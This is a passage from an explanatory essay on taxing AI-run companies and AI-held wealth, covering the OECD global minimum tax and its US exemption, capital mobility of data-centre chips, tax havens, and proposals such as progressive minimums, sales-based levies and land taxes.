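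Under the new arrangement, other countries can't apply the income inclusion rule or the undertaxed profits rule to groups with an American parent. The official justification, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026), is that US law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The exemption applies to financial years from January 1, 2026, and only the United States qualified at the start, according to the accounting firm RSM.

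Grant Thornton points out that American groups still owe other countries' domestic top-up taxes, so an American AI company that books profits in Ireland pays the Irish top-up. If it books them in a country without such a tax, the United States can apply its own minimum tax on foreign earnings, but no other government can add a top-up. Other governments also can't top up the tax on its US profits. Four big technology companies paid 4.9% on their 2025 US profits, though the rate would probably be higher under the global minimum tax's method, which counts postponed tax.

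The minimum tax still has large gaps elsewhere. Michel counts about 55 jurisdictions that have started to apply it, and Retail Banker International reports that India and China have not yet done so. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) describes domestic top-up taxes as a primary way to protect each country's tax base, so a country that introduces one can still collect tax from American groups.

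Sarson thinks the agreement has held together, but barely. Other large economies have little room to negotiate an exemption like the American one unless they have similar minimum taxes of their own. He also warned that countries could weaken the 15% minimum by giving the money back through tax incentives. The January package gives more favourable treatment to some incentives for real economic activity, which could include data centres. The OECD has promised to review the system by 2029, according to RegFollower.

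### First results

The OECD (2026) estimates that the minimum tax will eventually reduce profit shifting by 23% to 45% and raise annual global corporate tax revenue by 3.2% to 5.4%. It also expects differences between countries' effective tax rates to shrink by about a fifth to a quarter. These figures come from a model that compares the current rules with a world that never had them.

Company accounts also provide evidence for the first year. *MNE responses to the Global Minimum Tax* compares groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after 2024. According to Michel, effective tax rates rose by 1.7 percentage points among covered groups. The OECD found no statistically significant fall in these groups' investment or employment.

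Michel, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, considers this reassurance premature. Using other research, he calculates that the tax increase could eventually reduce investment by about 8%. He also points out that the tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in 2024, about a third of what the OECD had projected a year earlier. One year is indeed too short to judge investment, because companies plan large projects long in advance. But his 8% figure is based on estimates for ordinary companies, not AI-run ones that reinvest everything regardless of the tax.

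For such a company, a tax increase of 1.7 points would slow growth from 20% to 19.7%. If the company went from paying nothing to paying the full 15%, its growth would slow to 17%, and AI agents would hold half of all wealth in year 36 instead of year 30. The minimum tax collects less than a fifth of the break-even amount, though finance ministries may still consider it a success.

The Swiss results suggest that a tax on a few very large companies can still be worth collecting. The 50 largest listed groups in Switzerland owed about CHF564 million in top-up tax for 2025, and two of them owed three-quarters of it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss tax revenues get bump from OECD minimum tax rate* (2026). The accounting firm Deloitte doubts that Switzerland will raise the CHF1.5 billion to CHF3.5 billion a year it expected, partly because of the American exemption.

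### Building the next machines elsewhere

Even a minimum tax with no loopholes would leave companies free to build in countries that charge only the minimum. Trammell and Patel argue that this freedom matters much more when capital grows quickly. An owner can shift capital abroad without moving a factory, by putting all new investment into the low-tax country instead of the high-tax one.

Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor sends all new investment to the other country, Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this happens within a year.

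Their example assumes that the old machines wear out slowly. The next table adds chips that lose 30% of their value each year. The investor lets the chips in the high-tax country run down and buys all replacements in the low-tax country.

| Return after depreciation | Low-tax country has twice as much: machines that last | Low-tax country has twice as much: chips that lose 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
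| 5% | 8 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 2.2 years | 9 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 5 months |

At low returns, depreciation makes far more difference. An owner of AI chips could therefore move most of their capital within a year or two, even without the explosive growth Trammell and Patel have in mind. The table leaves out the tax itself, which would slow the move by taking some of the money the investor wanted to redirect.

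Trammell and Patel expect capital to depreciate faster, both because of technical progress and because complex machines tend to wear out faster than simple ones. They note that people once assumed capital lost 5% to 10% of its value each year.

### What holds AI capital in place?

Skilled labour is the main thing tying investment to a country today. A company that moves to a place with no tax and few engineers may earn less than it did at home. Trammell and Patel expect this tie to disappear under full automation, when robot factories could operate in places with hardly any people. New technology might even let owners put productive capital in international waters or outer space, beyond any country's tax laws.

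Data centres already depend less on local workers. Trammell and Patel observe that American companies are building them in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the oil there. Electricity probably limits movement more than labour does, because a company can ship chips in weeks but may wait years for a power plant. Binder's initial pace for electricity generation is a doubling every four years. If a country with 2% of the world's data centre capacity expanded it at that pace, it would have about 10% after ten years, even if nobody else built anything.

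Losing the buildings, cooling systems and grid connections would hardly deter an owner from moving the chips abroad to avoid a break-even tax, even though these assets last longer than the chips. Suppose a data centre is worth 100, with 60 in chips and 40 in everything else. If the owner moved the chips and abandoned the rest, the loss of 40 would equal less than two and a half years of a 17% wealth tax on the whole data centre.

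Some machines can't be moved abroad because they have to be near their customers. A robot that cleans homes in Germany has to be in Germany, but a chip used to answer German customers' questions can be almost anywhere with a good internet connection. Governments may therefore find it easier to tax such robots than such chips, and easiest of all to tax sales to customers in their country.

The supply of chips constrains tax havens more than their location or population does. Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) points out that the essential steps in making semiconductors take place in several countries, and that no country could quickly do all of them alone. If the countries that control those steps agreed to supply only companies that paid the tax, a haven with a zero rate could still have trouble getting chips for its data centres. Such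 an agreement would need only a few governments, but it would give other countries a reason to develop their own chip industries. The American threat to retaliate over the minimum tax suggests that even those few governments wouldn't easily agree.

### Could a tax haven outgrow the countries that oppose it?

Governments can pressure tax havens today because havens have small economies. In 2010, the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments from America to any foreign bank that failed to report its American account holders. According to Trammell and Patel, this led Switzerland to abandon its banking secrecy. The sanction would have cost the United States relatively little and Swiss banks a great deal.

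Trammell and Patel fear that this advantage will disappear when capital can grow without workers. A country that attracted most new investment could soon have a larger economy than the countries trying to punish it, and might even threaten them militarily.

Davidson's essay asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow everyone else combined. He argues that growth may speed up as an economy gets larger, because output can be used to build more AI systems and robots, which produce more output. A large country would then grow faster than a small one, and its share of the world economy would keep rising.

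But countries trade, and a group of smaller economies that traded with each other could grow as fast as a single economy of the same total size. Davidson therefore concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter. He thinks leading in AI could raise its share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

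He finds more convincing the objection that other countries can copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would also compete to sell their systems abroad, where most factories and workers are, so much of the new production might take place outside the United States. The government would have to block many profitable sales to prevent this. RAND also leaves open whether an early lead in AI would last or fade as rivals invest and imitate.

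These objections apply even more strongly to a small tax haven, which would start far below half of world output and depend on imported technology. But a haven could also grow by attracting other countries' capital. If it attracted all AI-held wealth in the 30-year example, it would have half of the world's wealth in year 30. At a return of 100%, it would reach half in about seven years. Other governments would have time to impose sanctions, but they would have to act while the haven still needed their chips and customers.

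Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world without help from a haven. It would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI and would have to build physical capital before rivals caught up. If it began with $1 trillion of capital that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. He considers this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". A yearly tax would come too late to slow such a company, because it would overtake the rest of the world before the first bill was due.

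### A higher rate for the largest companies

Windfall Trust wants to use the global minimum tax as the basis for a progressive tax on company profits. Countries would gradually raise the minimum for the most profitable groups, perhaps to 25%, and could set their own lower rates for smaller companies. A company like OpenAI might pay 30% or more if it earned $100 billion a year.

In the 30-year example, a 25% tax would delay the halfway point to year 42, and a 30% tax would delay it to year 45. Windfall Trust designed its plan to protect government revenue, and estimates that a 25% minimum would raise at least $400 billion more a year. The same collection method could in theory support an 85% rate, because if one country refused to charge the tax, others could collect it instead. But the incentive to defeat the system would be far greater than at 15%.

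Windfall Trust would also expand Pillar One, a stalled plan to let countries tax more of the profits of companies that have customers there. The plan applies to a quarter of a company's "residual" profit, which is profit above 10% of revenue. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 billion and profit of $40 billion. Its residual profit is $30 billion, and the countries where it has customers could tax $7.5 billion of that. If a tenth of its sales were in France, France could tax $750 million of the profit. Windfall Trust would raise the share from a quarter to as much as half.

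This change would spread the revenue more widely, but Windfall Trust says it wouldn't alter the total collected. It would slow a company's growth only if it moved profits from a low-tax country to a higher-tax one.

The progressive tax needs agreement among nearly all large economies. Windfall Trust expects tax experts to be deeply sceptical, but argues that politics can change quickly in a crisis, as when governments sent people money directly during the Covid pandemic. Negotiations continue. Participating countries have asked the OECD for a plan to keep working on taxes for the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Countries at the United Nations are also discussing a rule against profit shifting. In *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026), Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for the rule, puts the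 gains at $394 billion and says that the European Union and Britain oppose the rule.

### Taxing by place of sale

A large market such as the European Union could tax companies according to where their customers are, without waiting for a global agreement. If a fifth of a company's sales were in the EU, the EU could tax a fifth of its worldwide profits. The company could escape the tax only by no longer selling there, not by moving its chips, headquarters or model weights.

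The EU could collect at most the profit that the company made from European customers, because the company would do better to leave than to pay more. Countries that together have most of the company's customers would therefore have to cooperate to slow its growth to 3%. The table assumes that every sale is equally profitable, that participating countries tax their share of profits at the 85% break-even rate, and that other countries charge nothing.

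| Share of sales in participating countries | Company grows by | AI agents hold half in year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 30 |
| 20% | 16.6% | 37 |
| 50% | 11.5% | 58 |
| 80% | 6.4% | 141 |
| 100% | 3% | Never |

A tax by place of sale, like a token tax, would collect little from an AI agent that traded mainly with other AI-run companies in a tax haven or used its machines to build more machines for itself. The tax would work best in the early years, while AI companies still depended on human customers for revenue.

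A border charge would apply the same idea to products instead of company accounts. Suppose an AI-run company in a country that doesn't tax it sells €100 of services to European customers and earns a profit of €40. An 85% tax on that profit would have taken €34, so the EU could charge 34% on the sale. AI services don't pass through a customs post, so European customers or payment companies would have to collect the money. Officials would also need to know the company's profit margin, because a company that earned only €10 on each €100 of sales would lose money on every sale at the same 34% rate and leave.

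The company might pass some of the charge on to Europeans through higher prices, especially if they had no good alternative. Its home country might also retaliate. The threat from Congress was enough to make much of the world exempt American groups from a tax of only 15%, so even a market as large as the EU might find an 85% charge too hard to maintain.

### Taxing what can't move

A single country can tax land and natural resources without driving them away. Trammell and Patel support higher taxes on both but expect them to do too little to limit inequality, because such taxes could raise at most about 5% of world income, the share that goes to natural resources.

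A land tax can't exceed the rent the land earns, because nobody would want to own a field that earns $1,000 a year in rent and is taxed $1,100. Governments also have to separate the value of the land from the value of what people have added to it, such as a farm's irrigation system. City land would increase the amount a land tax could collect, because people pay more to live and work near each other. Trammell and Patel expect this extra value to fade as capital becomes able to move anywhere.

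A land tax would also mostly not affect an AI agent that rented its sites, because the tax falls on the landowner. If the agent owned land that provided 5% of its income, a tax that took all the income from that land would cut the agent's growth only from 20% to 19%.

Countries with unusually cheap power could charge more while such places were scarce. If a data centre earned 20% a year in one country and could earn 17% in the next best place, the government could take up to 3 percentage points of the return each year before the owner would do better by leaving. That would cut growth from 20% to 17%, about the same reduction as the global minimum tax would make at its full 15% rate, and the country could do it without other countries' agreement. As other countries built cheap power plants, the government could charge less.
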